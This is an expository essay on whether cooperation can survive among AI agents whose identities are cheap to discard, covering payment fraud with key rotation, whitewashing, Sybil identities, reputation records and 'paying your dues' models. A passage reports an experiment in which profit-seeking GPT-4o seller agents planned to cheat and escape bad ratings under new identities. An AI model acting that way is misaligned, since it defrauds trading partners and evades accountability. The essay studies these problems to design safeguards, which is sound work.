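# Cooperation among AI agents when identities are cheap to discard and replace

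## Why disposable identities threaten cooperation

In game theory, cooperation means keeping one's side of a bargain even when breaking it would bring a larger immediate gain. People and firms routinely cooperate with strangers, in large part because cheats face penalties later. They may get a bad reputation, lose customers or be expelled from a club. These penalties all depend on other people recognising the cheat the next time they meet. AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own over several steps and now usually run on a language model, have started to trade with one another under names that are very easy to create and abandon. Game theorists have long studied whether cooperation can survive under such conditions, and AI agents are a rather extreme case.

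Suppose an agent agrees to sell another agent a weather forecast, takes the payment and sends nothing. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes how such a purchase normally works over x402, a protocol that lets software pay for things on the web. The buyer sends an ordinary web request, and the server replies with a price, perhaps one cent in a digital token that tracks the dollar. The buyer then signs a payment, and the data should arrive within seconds. Nobody opens an account and no human takes part.

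The buyer cannot get the money back. Payments under x402's basic scheme are final, and x402 has no hold that lapses when a seller fails to deliver, as Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026) point out in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*. (They work for a company building such a hold, so they have a reason to stress the gap.) The buyer can warn others about the seller's key, the cryptographic credential that serves as its name. But the seller switches to a new key, which the warning doesn't cover, and is back within the hour with the same forecasts at the same price.

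One cent is a trivial loss, of course. But the same steps work for bigger sums and for thousands of buyers at a time, and the traffic is already considerable. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) cites counts of tens to hundreds of millions of x402 payments, with the caution that some of that volume may consist of people paying themselves. New names are cheap too. On ERC-8004, a public registry of agent identities that held 173,473 entries by mid-May 2026, a would-be cheat can open as many accounts as it likes for the price of the network fees, according to Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*

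An agent's *operator* is the person or organisation that runs it and gains from what it does. Its *identity* is the name, account or key that others know it by and that its record is attached to. The weather seller's operator carried out an *identity reset*, which the literature often calls whitewashing: it dropped an identity with a bad record and returned under a new one. An operator can also run several identities at once and hide that they belong together. These *Sybil identities* let it forge a good record, for instance by reviewing itself. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), an economic model of cheating by AI agents, treats resets as a problem in their own right and leaves Sybil identities aside.

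People were discarding and replacing identities long before AI agents could. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells the story of a woman who won sympathy in an online group for people with eating disorders by inventing an illness and an abusive boyfriend. When the members found out, they chased her away. She then joined other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, whose members also banished her, and was last heard from saying she was dying of AIDS. Changing identity online may take a few keystrokes, whereas offline, as Friedman and Resnick observe, it can involve national governments and cosmetic surgery.

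### The prisoner's dilemma and what restrains a cheat

The standard model of the temptation to cheat is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are from Friedman and Resnick, with player A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
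| **A defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A earns one more by defecting (2 instead of 1, or 0 instead of −1), and the same is true for B. Two self-interested players therefore both defect and get 0, although each would have earned 1 if both had cooperated. The weather sale does not fit the model exactly, because the buyer pays before the seller has to do anything, and Friedman and Resnick concede that many real dealings are not pure prisoner's dilemmas. They use the game because it isolates the choice between a selfish act that hurts someone else and a cooperative one that benefits both.

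Recent language models play the one-off version much as the theory predicts. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports an experiment in which six models played several such dilemmas with one another. They averaged 0.072 on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

Cooperation depends on players expecting their actions today to have consequences later. The simplest way to create those consequences is repetition, in which the same two players meet again and either can punish the other's defection. Tewolde gives the example of a supplier who provides reliable service today to keep a valuable customer. Each partner must remember the other, but no public record is needed.

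*Reputation* extends the same discipline to strangers. It is what others can learn about an identity's past conduct and use in deciding how to treat it, such as the ratings a buyer reads before choosing a seller. *Informal sanctions* are penalties that other members impose without a central authority. Members may refuse to deal with the offender, give up some of their own resources to have the offender punished, or vote for expulsion. Like reputation, these penalties work only if others can identify the offender.

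Friedman and Resnick's model shows how such discipline works when names are permanent. Members of a large group pair off at random each round to play the game above, and everyone can see the full history of every name. After each round, some members leave and newcomers, whose names have no record, replace them. Everyone follows the same rule: cooperate, except against a name that broke the rule last round.

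If one member in ten leaves after each round, a member in good standing who defects loses more than they gain. Defecting earns 2 in the current round instead of the 1 from cooperating, a gain of 1. In the next round, the new partner defects as punishment and the offender has to cooperate to regain good standing, so the offender earns −1 instead of 1. That loss of 2 becomes 1.8 after allowing for the one-in-ten chance that the offender has left by then, which is still more than the gain of 1. Defecting brings no net gain as long as no more than half the group leaves each round.

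Suppose members can change names freely. Each round, a cheat can take its 2, discard its name, and meet its next partner as a newcomer, with whom the rule calls for cooperation. Over an expected stay of ten rounds, the cheat collects 20, while an honest member collects 10 even if it never meets a cheat. Once enough members start cheating this way, cheats mostly meet other cheats, and everyone's payoff falls back to 0.

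### When cheating pays

The comparison in that example holds quite generally. Let $g$ be what an operator gains now by cheating instead of dealing honestly. Afterwards it has two possible futures. It can keep the marked name and put up with whatever the others do to it, or it can pay some cost $F$ for a new identity and start afresh. It will pick the better one. Write $V_{\text{good}}$, $V_{\text{marked}}$ and $V_{\text{new}}$ for the payoffs it can expect in future from keeping a good name, from keeping a marked one and from starting with an empty one. Honesty is the better policy only if

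$$g \le V_{\text{good}} - \max(V_{\text{marked}},\; V_{\text{new}} - F).$$

The right-hand side is the future income an agent loses by cheating. If names are permanent, a cheater cannot start afresh, and in the example it loses $9 - 7.2 = 1.8$, which is more than the gain of 1. If names are free and newcomers are treated the same as veterans (names with a record of good conduct), $F$ is zero and $V_{\text{new}}$ equals $V_{\text{good}}$. The cheater then loses $9 - 9 = 0$, so any gain makes cheating worthwhile.

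Two obvious responses fail at this point. Giving members more to look forward to, through longer stays or better business, raises $V_{\text{good}}$ and $V_{\text{new}}$ by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at zero. Punishing harder doesn't help either. If the group refused ever to cooperate with a marked name again, $V_{\text{marked}}$ would drop from 7.2 to 0, but nothing would change because no cheat would still be using that name. Harsher treatment of marked names deters cheating only when a cheat would do better to keep the name than to replace it.

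One exception is for the whole group to stop cooperating with everybody as soon as anybody defects. A defector could not escape this punishment by changing names, so newcomers could be fully trusted until someone defects. Friedman and Resnick show that this is a consistent strategy for everyone to follow, but that one mistyped key or one member who enjoys causing harm ends cooperation for good.

In real markets $g$ also varies. In the model that Gatta and colleagues built, an agent's reputation determines how much business customers entrust to it. An honest agent earns a fee on that volume, while a dishonest one can steal part of the volume itself. If the fee is 5 per cent and the agent can steal everything entrusted to it, cheating gains it an extra 95 per cent of that sum, which grows with its reputation. A better reputation therefore increases both the value of staying honest and the gain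 from cheating, and which effect is larger depends on how quickly the agent can rebuild the lost business under a new identity.

The same model helps explain why the condition has to take the larger of two futures. Gatta and colleagues split reputation into a score and the depth of the record behind it. An agent that cheats and keeps its name sees its score fall but retains much of its depth, while one that starts again loses both. A seller with thousands of completed jobs may well prefer to keep its name after a bad mark, but a seller with five loses almost nothing by starting again, so easily replaced identities do the most damage where records are short.

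Each remedy changes one term in the condition. Reputation and informal sanctions lower $V_{\text{marked}}$, subject to the limit just described. Dues, the worse treatment a newcomer must accept before others deal with it as a veteran, lower $V_{\text{new}}$. In the example, dues would have to make a name with no history worth at least 1 less than a good one. An entry fee raises $F$.

A deposit reduces the gain from cheating if the agent forfeits it when someone proves the cheating. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which a seller earns 4 dollars by honestly selling a good product and 6 dollars by passing off a bad product as good, so the gain from cheating, $g$, is 2 dollars. If the seller has an 8-dollar deposit at risk and the buyer complains successfully, the seller loses 2 dollars instead of earning 6.

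Binding each identity to its operator removes the option of a fresh start. Cooperation then requires only that $g \le V_{\text{good}} - V_{\text{marked}}$, so ordinary reputation can sustain it again. Binding need not end anonymity. Friedman and Resnick propose an issuer that grants each person a single name per community, using encryption that keeps the issuer from learning which name belongs to whom.

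### Why AI agents fit the case

A builder who closes his company to escape bad reviews loses staff, premises and trade credit, and his creditors may still find him. Online platforms can make escape harder by asking for verified bank details or business papers. An agent may have no such ties, and Gatta and colleagues argue that its operator can often abandon it and set up a replacement with few consequences. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that software is so easy to duplicate that a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. A new copy has all the skills of the old one and none of its history, so an agent's $F$ can be close to the price of a new key.

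Many agents also exist for a single task. An operator starts one, has it book a trip or buy some data, and shuts it down. Such an identity has no future income to lose, so its own $V_{\text{good}}$ is about zero. But the operator continues, and the relevant income is its total under all its names. If the operator is held responsible in its next deal for a one-day agent's misconduct, the agent's short life does not harm cooperation. If nobody can trace the operator, every agent it launches is in the position of the weather seller. The buyer has little reason to care whether the operator planned the fraud or the agent arrived at it while pursuing a profit target.

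There is some evidence that language models will plan to escape a bad reputation by taking a new identity, even without being told to. Lei and colleagues put ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, into a ten-round market where ratings were the only check on fraud. The sellers had instructions to maximise profit and no instruction to cheat. When the experimenters probed their intentions before they acted, 63.4 per cent of the probes for re-entry found a plan to shed a bad record by returning under a new identity, and all of the probes for exit found a plan to cheat before leaving. These are stated plans, which are weaker evidence than actual resets, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Buyers also had money to spare and bought everything on offer, so bad ratings did not reduce a seller's sales. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether ratings deter fraud, but it does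 show that a profit target can be enough to prompt a plan to change identity.

Can reputation and informal sanctions sustain cooperation in large groups of short-lived agents that can freely rename themselves? Where these fail, what can support or replace them?

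## How group size and turnover weaken shared enforcement

Large groups can threaten cooperation, as easy renaming does. To see the effect of group size, suppose that every agent keeps a single name for as long as it stays in the group. After each round, a share α of the members, the *turnover rate*, leaves and is replaced by newcomers, so a member can expect to stay for 1/α rounds. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma above.

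### Contagion

The economists Michihiro Kandori, in 1992, and Glenn Ellison, in 1994, showed that a group can sustain cooperation even if nobody recognises anybody. Each member cooperates until it sees someone defect, and from then on defects against everyone. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) call this a contagion strategy in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*. The victim of a defection defects against its next partner, who does the same to the next, and eventually the defection spreads back to the member who started it. A patient member therefore has a reason not to defect first.

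How well this deters defection depends on how soon it spreads back to the offender. Each defecting member can cause at most one new partner to defect per round, so the number of defectors at most doubles each round, and in a group of 1,000 it takes at least ten rounds to reach everybody. A defector earns 2 from every partner who still cooperates, so on average it earns more than the 1 per round from mutual cooperation until about half the group is defecting.

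Suppose one member in ten leaves after each round and the contagion spreads as fast as possible. Compared with staying honest, an agent that starts defecting permanently loses about 5 in total in a group of 10 and about 1 in a group of 100, but gains about 2 in a group of 1,000. Real contagion is slower because defectors sometimes meet each other and because newcomers, who have seen no defection, start out cooperating.

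More patient members can sustain cooperation in larger groups. But if members know only the outcomes of their own meetings, cooperation fails in any population that is large relative to their patience (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021, *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*).

### Punishing everyone for one mistake

Publicly announcing every defection would remove the delay, because the whole group could stop cooperating at once. But a single mistyped key can trigger this collective punishment, and the problem gets much worse as the group grows.

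If each member defects by accident with probability ε in any round, perhaps because a connection dropped, the chance that nobody in a group of $M$ defects is $(1-\varepsilon)^M$. When ε is 0.01, that chance is about 90 per cent in a group of 10 and 37 per cent in a group of 100. In a group of 1,000 it is about 0.004 per cent, so almost every round of cooperation triggers the punishment.

The natural remedy is to forgive, by ending punishment after a set number of rounds or when a random public signal appears. Ellison showed that cooperation can survive small amounts of noise with such a signal. For a given error rate, though, larger groups still cooperate less. If each round containing a defection leads to just one round of punishment, a group of 100 cooperates in about 61 per cent of rounds and a group of 1,000 in about half.

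Those figures hold only if members still want to cooperate in the good rounds, and in a large group they don't. If another member slips in a round, punishment follows anyway, so cheating on purpose adds no penalty. An agent's cheating changes the future only when every other member has behaved perfectly, which in the group of 1,000 happens about once in 23,000 rounds. With one member in ten leaving each round and a 1 per cent error rate, even permanent punishment deters nobody once the group has more than about 60 members. A forgiving trigger is milder, so it stops working in even smaller groups. For a group of 1,000 to rely on permanent punishment, its members would have to keep their error rate to about 0.06 per cent.

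### Punishing only the offender

Friedman and Resnick's rule avoids all this by having members defect only against names that broke it last round. When one member breaks the rule by mistake, its next partner punishes it and nobody else is punished. With a 1 per cent error rate, about 1 per cent of members are in bad standing at any time, whether the group has 100 members or 100,000. The condition for deterrence does not contain $M$ either, and requires only that turnover not exceed one half. If 60 per cent left each round, the expected loss from punishment would be 0.8, less than the gain of 1 from cheating, so punishment would not deter it.

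In that model, members don't know in advance when they will leave. Friedman and Resnick concede that members who choose when to leave have a reason to defect just before they do, and an agent launched for one job knows that job is its last. A low average turnover rate therefore doesn't ensure that such agents will cooperate.

The record can contain a fair number of mistakes. Let $m$ be the chance that a cheat goes unrecorded and $f$ the chance that an honest act goes down as cheating. Cheating raises the probability of a bad mark by $1-m-f$. At a turnover of one in ten, the punishment costs the offender 1.8 on average, so honesty pays roughly as long as

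$$1.8\,(1-m-f) \ge 1.$$

The two error rates can therefore add up to about 44 per cent before the rule collapses.

But a record deters only if the next partner sees it. The mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who studied why people help those known to have helped others, arrived at a simple condition. Let helping cost the giver $c$ and benefit the receiver $b$, and let $q$ be the chance that a member knows its partner's record. Everyone helps unless they know that the partner refuses to help. A helper then receives $b$ and pays $c$ in each round. Somebody who never helps pays nothing and receives $b$ only from partners who don't know its record, which comes to $(1-q)b$. Helping is the better policy if $b - c > (1-q)b$, which simplifies to

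$$q > \frac{c}{b}.$$

In the dilemma used here, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives its partner 2 whatever the partner does, so $c = 1$ and $b = 2$. More than half of all partners must therefore know the record. Turnover raises this threshold, because a cheat who has just arrived has no record and everyone helps it once. The condition becomes $q(1-\alpha) > c/b$, where $q$ is the share of partners who know the record and $\alpha$ is the share of the group that leaves each round. At a turnover of one in ten, $q$ must exceed 0.56. If every partner knows the record, the condition again requires that less than half the group leaves each round.

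Growth weakens shared enforcement by lowering $q$, the chance that a member knows another's reputation. If each member can keep track of 50 others through experience and gossip, $q$ is about $50/M$ in a group of $M$ members. A group with $b/c = 2$ can then sustain cooperation only up to 100 members. If $b/c = 10$, the limit is 500. With a public register, $q$ need not fall as the group grows, because looking up one name among 100,000 is no harder than among 100.

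However, people do not always make good use of such a register. *Cooperation among strangers with and without a monetary system* (Bigoni, Camera and Casari, 2020) reports an experiment with groups of four strangers in which helpers could pay for an accurate record of their partner's past conduct. Helpers cooperated 37.5 per cent of the time, against 48.2 per cent in groups without that option. In a variant, the person needing help could pay to publish what the helper did, and cooperation was 49.4 per cent. Neither option significantly improved cooperation. Software agents might check records more diligently, particularly if lookups are nearly free, but $q$ stays at zero if nobody consults the register.

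### What the record has to contain

Suppose an agent refuses to deal with a known cheat, as the rule requires. If the register records only the refusal, the agent's next partner cannot tell whether it was justified or an ordinary betrayal. The agent then has to choose between punishing cheats and protecting its own reputation. This is a known weakness of image scoring, in which helping raises a member's score and refusing lowers it. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, in *Indirect reciprocity with simple records*, conclude that image scoring does not provide robust incentives. Systems that instead judge each act by the recipient's standing need more information than members can reliably get.

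Clark and colleagues' *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* works out how much information is enough to sustain cooperation. In its model, members of an unlimited population meet at random, stay for an uncertain time and see only their current partner's record, which may contain errors. The two main kinds of record are first-order records, which list only what a member did, as on eBay, and second-order records, which also list what each partner did to that member in the same meeting. Neither shows how those partners had treated anyone else.

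Second-order records are enough for cooperation when members stay long and errors are rare. Members in good standing cooperate with each other, and both sides defect whenever either is in bad standing. The record therefore shows mutual defection when a member punishes a cheat, but one-sided defection when a member betrays an honest partner. Because the partner's move reveals whether a defection was justified, nobody has to trace the partner's history any further. Offenders have a reason to accept punishment because it eventually restores their good standing.

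With first-order records, whether members can sustain cooperation depends on the payoffs. Clark and colleagues consider only equilibria in which each member strictly prefers its prescribed move and no pair settles for an outcome that is worse for both than another they could sustain. Cooperation then requires that defecting gain more against a defector than against a cooperator, and that either this difference be large or the gain from cheating a cooperator be small. In the dilemma used here, defecting gains exactly 1 against either kind of partner, so first-order records support no cooperation.

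Some earlier work reached a less strict conclusion. Clark and colleagues cite a model by Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin in which perfectly patient players see a sample of their partner's past actions, and cooperation survives even though a small fraction of players always defects. That equilibrium relies on players choosing at random between moves. The disagreement hardly matters in a market of agents, because a register can log what both sides did in each deal. Such a register is only slightly larger than one that logs one side, and it lets an agent turn away a known cheat without damaging its own record.

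### Members who always cheat

The deliberate cheats considered so far stop when cheating no longer benefits them. Large groups, however, are likely to include a few members who defect regardless, from malice or bad programming. Ellison warned that a single such "crazy" player would undo contagion. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a much broader result for groups whose members can respond only to how many people cooperate, not to particular individuals.

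The argument starts from the fact that a rational member can always imitate a bad one. To the rest of the group, this looks exactly as if there had been one more bad member from the start. If members are unsure how many bad members there are, and 11 is about as likely as 10, the group's response to one extra defector has to be mild, so imitation cannot lower the rational member's payoff much. Yet a defector always earns more than a cooperator in the same group, and the gap grows with every round in which the rational member cooperates. Both can be true only if rational members hardly ever cooperate.

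Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem implies that if each member independently has a 1 per cent chance of being an incorrigible defector, then with the payoffs used here, rational members can cooperate at most about 50 per cent of the time in a group of 1,000, 16 per cent in a group of 10,000 and 1.6 per cent in a group of a million. These limits hold however patient the members are and however accurately they observe past totals, unlike the failure of contagion. The proof requires uncertainty about the number of incorrigible defectors. If everyone knew that there were exactly ten, they could tell when an eleventh member defected.

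Letting members recognise each other does little on its own to sustain cooperation, according to *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), an earlier version of the work. Even with visible identities, cooperation fails when the group is large relative to its members' patience, and the limit on size grows with the square of patience. In terms of turnover, if a group quadruples, its members need to stay about twice as long for it to remain within the limit. A name only helps an agent recognise partners it has already met, and in a large group it rarely meets them again. Splitting into smaller groups can restore cooperation, but members then lose trade with outsiders.

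A few cheats do limited damage when the group can push their income below the average, as long as they keep the same identities. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) study large groups that can reward or punish particular members. If some members never contribute to a shared project, the others will not fund it voluntarily, even when the group rewards contributors. The project becomes possible if the group can penalise those who don't contribute. Shared records of individual conduct allow something similar in the prisoner's dilemma, since partners can refuse to cooperate with a known defector, who then earns 0 per round while honest members earn close to 1.

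### An experiment with groups of two to thirty-two

In theory, then, larger groups weaken cooperation through slow punishment, accumulated errors, missing information and players who always cheat. *Money and Trust Among Strangers* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2013) tested how group size affects cooperation among people when information and the payoffs from cooperation stay fixed. The experiment recruited 448 undergraduates at Purdue University for ten sessions, half with the tokens described below and half without.

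In each round the computer paired people at random and gave one person in each pair the chance to help the other. Helping cut the helper's payoff from 8 to 2 and raised the other's from 8 to 20. Roles changed at random, and nobody learned who their partner was. Everyone saw how the group as a whole was behaving, and this information was equally accurate at every group size. After each round there was usually a 93 per cent chance of another.

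Full cooperation was an equilibrium, meaning no member could gain by being the only one to refuse. Each member earns 3 more per round on average when everyone helps than when nobody does, and someone deciding whether to help can expect about 13 further rounds. Helping means giving up 6 now, but a refusal that ended cooperation would lose the member about 40 over those rounds. This holds in groups of 2 and of 32.

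Participants helped less often in larger groups. Pairs helped in 70.7 per cent of encounters, groups of four in 49.1 per cent, groups of eight in fewer still, and groups of 32 in about 28 per cent. Each person played four sequences of rounds in groups of two, four or eight, then a fifth in a group of 32. Because the largest groups always came last, practice or fatigue may account for part of the final drop.

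Camera and colleagues offer two explanations. In a pair, the person you help today is the one who can help you tomorrow, but in a group of 32 the chance of meeting the same partner twice in a row is 3.2 per cent. A larger group is also more likely to contain people who follow different rules, which makes it harder to settle on one. For example, some may stop helping altogether after a single refusal while others carry on.

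In the other five sessions the experimenters handed out tokens that nobody could redeem. A person who needed help could offer a token for it, and a helper could insist on one. Nobody had to use the tokens, so people could still play exactly as in the sessions without them, and in theory the tokens added nothing.

In practice, tokens changed behaviour a great deal. Without them, 45.6 per cent of potential helpers gave help freely. When the other person had a token to offer, 50.4 per cent helped in exchange for it and 44.0 per cent refused, so few helped for free. With tokens, cooperation no longer fell as groups grew, and in groups of 32 it was nearly twice as high as without them, but in pairs tokens reduced cooperation by 19 per cent.

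The tokens worked in large groups because helpers could rely on a token they held instead of trusting the whole group. A person who helps for a token only has to believe that the next stranger will accept it, rather than that 31 strangers will punish defectors. Someone else's refusal to help does not undermine that belief. Bigoni and colleagues point out that the trading rule ignores past conduct and involves no collective punishment. A token is in effect a record of one good deed, and because it carries no name, its holder can change names without affecting its value.

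Pairs didn't need tokens, because each person could return the other's help directly. Once they had tokens, they came to expect payment instead of giving help freely, although giving freely had worked better. Since roles changed at random, a person could need help several times in a row and run out of tokens, and helpers gave to partners without a token only 13.9 per cent of the time.

A later experiment, reported in *Partners or Strangers?* (Bigoni, Camera and Casari, 2019), let people choose between a fixed partner and a larger group of strangers with potentially higher payoffs. People were reluctant to join the larger groups, and when they did, cooperation collapsed unless a stable system of token trade emerged. The students in these experiments had used money all their lives, so they may have recognised the use of tokens sooner than people or programs without that background would.

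Agents that pay each other can still be cheated. Tokens solve the problem of finding a stranger willing to go first only if something else guarantees the exchange. In the experiment, the software swapped help and token at the same moment, so nobody could take a token and then refuse to help. But the buyer of the weather forecast in the previous section lost money because payment came before delivery.

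Cooperation fell as groups grew from two people to 32, and about half of the fall came between two and four. Four is still a small group, but its members can no longer be sure whom they are dealing with. Bigoni and colleagues also report a repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment that kept groups at four and varied only what players knew. Cooperation was 81.5 per cent when players could see each other's identity and past actions, and about 59 per cent when they could not. Losing the ability to recognise others can therefore cause much of the decline that people attribute to group size.

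In experiments where people pay into a common fund, larger groups often contribute more. Bigoni and colleagues cite one with groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 in which the small groups came no closer to the ideal contribution than the large ones. They caution that each contribution in such designs usually produces more total benefit in a larger group, which favours cooperation. When members can pay to penalise each other, group size also changes who can afford to punish whom. But if agents have lasting names and everyone consults a shared register, a larger market gives them no built-in reason to cooperate less.

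## Why newcomers must be treated worse when identities are free

A group of any size can punish cheats individually if its members keep their names permanently. When names are free, a cheat can escape punishment by taking a new one, so the group needs another way to deter cheating. Friedman and Resnick show that the least wasteful way is to treat every newcomer badly for a while, including the honest ones.

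Some online groups learned from experience to distrust newcomers. Friedman and Resnick recount how a girl who said she was 15 deceived a support group of about 400 parents of premature babies for months. Many parents then stopped posting. The group agreed to let a coordinator check that members were parents of premature babies, and the suspicion put off some honest newcomers.

### The model with free names and mistakes

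As before, $M$ members pair off at random each round to play the prisoner's dilemma, newcomers replace a share α of them after each round, and everybody can see the history of every name. But now any member can also take a new name for free between rounds, and a member who does so looks exactly like a newcomer.

Members still defect by mistake with a small probability ε. They also occasionally lose their names by accident, so the group can't detect cheats simply by counting new names. According to Friedman and Resnick, a few malicious members would have much the same effect as the mistaken defections, because no incentive prevents either kind.

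Neither earlier rule works under these conditions. An offender can escape individual punishment by taking a new name, and in a large group accidental defections soon trigger any collective punishment.

### How dues work

Friedman and Resnick call their solution "paying your dues." Two veterans cooperate with each other, and so do two newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects with probability $q$. After one round of this, the newcomer counts as a veteran. If a player breaks these rules, it and its partners defect on each other for as long as it keeps the same name, so it does better to start again under a new one.

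Identity resets therefore still happen. A member who defects by mistake takes a new name, and its punishment is to be treated as a newcomer again. The group doesn't need to know who it was, because it treats everyone with an empty record worse than established members.

Veterans would prefer to defect on every newcomer, so the model needs a way to hold them to the probability $q$. Everyone sees a random number between 0 and 1 at the start of each round, and veterans may defect on newcomers only if it is below $q$. If a veteran defects on a newcomer in any other round, the other players can see that it broke the rule.

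The right value of $q$ follows from comparing a veteran's income with a newcomer's. Take a large group in which slips are rare, so that a share α of the members are newcomers and the rest are veterans. A veteran earns 1 from another veteran. From a newcomer, whom it meets with probability α, it earns 2 when it collects dues and 1 when it doesn't. Its average income per round is

$$1 + \alpha q.$$

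A newcomer earns 1 from another newcomer. From a veteran, whom it meets with probability $1-\alpha$, it earns −1 instead of 1 whenever the veteran collects, so its average income is

$$1 - 2q(1-\alpha).$$

The gap between the two is $q(2-\alpha)$. A member who cheats gains 1 now and has to be a newcomer next round, if it is still there, which has probability $1-\alpha$. Cheating brings no net gain when $(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)\,q \ge 1$. Dues hurt the group, so it should charge no more than it must:

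$$q = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)}.$$

The same condition deters newcomers from defecting on veterans. A newcomer who defects also gains 1, but then has to spend another round as a newcomer.

Every defection on a cooperator destroys 1, because the victim loses 2 and the defector gains only 1. A randomly chosen member is a veteran facing a newcomer and collecting dues with probability $\alpha(1-\alpha)q$, which equals $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$. The average payoff per round is therefore

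$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}.$$

| Turnover α | Expected stay (rounds) | Chance $q$ that a veteran collects | Newcomer's income | Veteran's income | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.52 | −0.01 | 1.01 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.58 | −0.05 | 1.06 | 0.947 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.84 | −0.18 | 1.25 | 0.824 |

With permanent names the average would be close to 1. When one in ten members leaves each round, the group loses about 5 per cent of what full cooperation would bring. Each member loses about half a unit over its lifetime, however long it stays, so the loss matters less when it has more rounds to make it up. Mistakes increase the loss only slightly. In a group of 1,000 where 1 per cent of moves go wrong, Friedman and Resnick's exact formula gives a $q$ of 0.60 instead of 0.58 when one in ten leaves each round.

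A newcomer takes a small loss in its first round, so an agent that could stay only one round would do better not to join. Agents that can stay longer accept the loss for the gains in later rounds. The dues work like an entry fee that veterans collect themselves, so no central authority is needed.

Outside the model, newcomers' dues are usually worse terms of trade and rarely plain betrayal. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear but shipped to established buyers at once, and that new sellers might have to accept lower prices. When people traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first and hope that the other would reciprocate. A new weather-data agent could likewise be required to deliver its first forecasts before it receives any money.

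### Why no other rule does much better

Dues look wasteful because most of the members subject to them are genuine newcomers, about eleven in twelve if one member in ten leaves each round and 1 per cent slip. A rule that punished only the offenders would restore almost full cooperation, and such a rule is conceivable even if nobody identifies individual offenders.

One possible way to reduce the burden of dues is to waive them after any round in which nobody defected improperly. A cheat who returned under a new identity would then face dues because of its own defection, while newcomers would often face none. With a 1 per cent error rate, this would help considerably in a group of 100, where more than a third of rounds would have no improper defections, but a group of 1,000 would almost never have such a round. Another possibility is to increase dues with the number of defections in the previous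 round.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no such refinement helps much in a large group. No equilibrium reaches a given average payoff above $1-\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, even one only slightly above it, once errors are rare enough and the group is large enough for that error rate.

A member thinking of cheating compares how others will treat its clean name next round with how they will treat a fresh one. A rule that spares newcomers in good times can deter this member only if its own defection would noticeably worsen the treatment of fresh names. In a group of 1,000 with a 1 per cent error rate, about ten members defect by accident each round, give or take three, so one more defection makes little difference. In a group of 100,000, about 1,000 defect by accident, give or take 31, and one more makes even less difference.

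The group could instead watch a few particular members and make everyone's dues depend on how they behave. But only a small fraction of members can have this role, because if many did, their accidental defections would again hide a single deliberate one. For nearly everyone else, cheating doesn't affect how new names are treated in the next round. Veterans must therefore be better off than newcomers on average, by enough to cancel the gain from cheating.

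The second idea is to open that gap between veterans' and newcomers' payoffs with as few defections as possible. When a veteran defects on a cooperating newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, so both changes widen the gap. When one newcomer defects on another, newcomers as a group lose 1 and veterans gain nothing. Defections among veterans lower veterans' payoffs, and a newcomer who defects on a veteran narrows the gap by gaining at the veteran's expense. So in any equilibrium that does about as well as dues, almost all defections must be by veterans against newcomers.

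Refusing newcomers altogether loses the group more income than dues do, because veterans lose those deals too. If everybody declined to cooperate with newcomers for their first round, newcomers would earn 0 and veterans 0.9 at a turnover of one in ten. The group would give up 19 per cent of its potential income, against 5 per cent with dues. This still wouldn't deter cheating, since a cheat would gain 1 and lose only 0.81 after allowing for the chance of leaving. Friedman and Resnick similarly argue that slow starts, in which newcomers build a record through low-stakes deals, waste value that dues would pass to veterans.

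The theorem applies only when turnover is below 0.3 per round and the group is large compared with $1/\varepsilon$, so that mistakes occur in almost every round. It does not cover a group of 20 whose members each slip once in a thousand moves. Such a group makes no mistakes in 98 per cent of rounds, and it could waive dues in nearly all rounds.

The same condition explains an apparent conflict with Ellison's finding that cooperation can survive small errors even when nobody recognises anybody. He held the group size fixed and let the error rate approach zero, so a mistake anywhere in the group is rare. Friedman and Resnick let the group grow first, so somebody makes a mistake in nearly every round. Friedman had found that, with the limits taken in that order, the most a group without names can sustain is 0. A group with free names and dues does far better, because members can still choose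 to keep a name and build a record on it.

### Members who stay only a few rounds

Dues can handle only so much turnover, because the probability $q$ cannot exceed 1. Setting $q = 1$ in the formula gives α ≈ 0.38, or an expected stay of about 2.6 rounds. At higher turnover, even if veterans defect on every newcomer, the penalty for starting again is too small to deter it. This limit comes from applying the formula beyond the range for which Friedman and Resnick proved their results.

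If newcomers also defect on each other, the payoff gap between them and veterans can grow to 2, and the condition for deterrence becomes $2(1-\alpha) \ge 1$. This harsher version deters defection at a turnover of up to one half, slightly more than the milder version allows and the same limit as with permanent names.

The effect of dues depends on what counts as a round. In the model a round is one deal, so if agents each complete 1,000 deals before leaving, turnover is 0.001 and dues reduce the group's payoff by only about 0.05 per cent. An agent launched for a single purchase has no later rounds in which to recover its dues.

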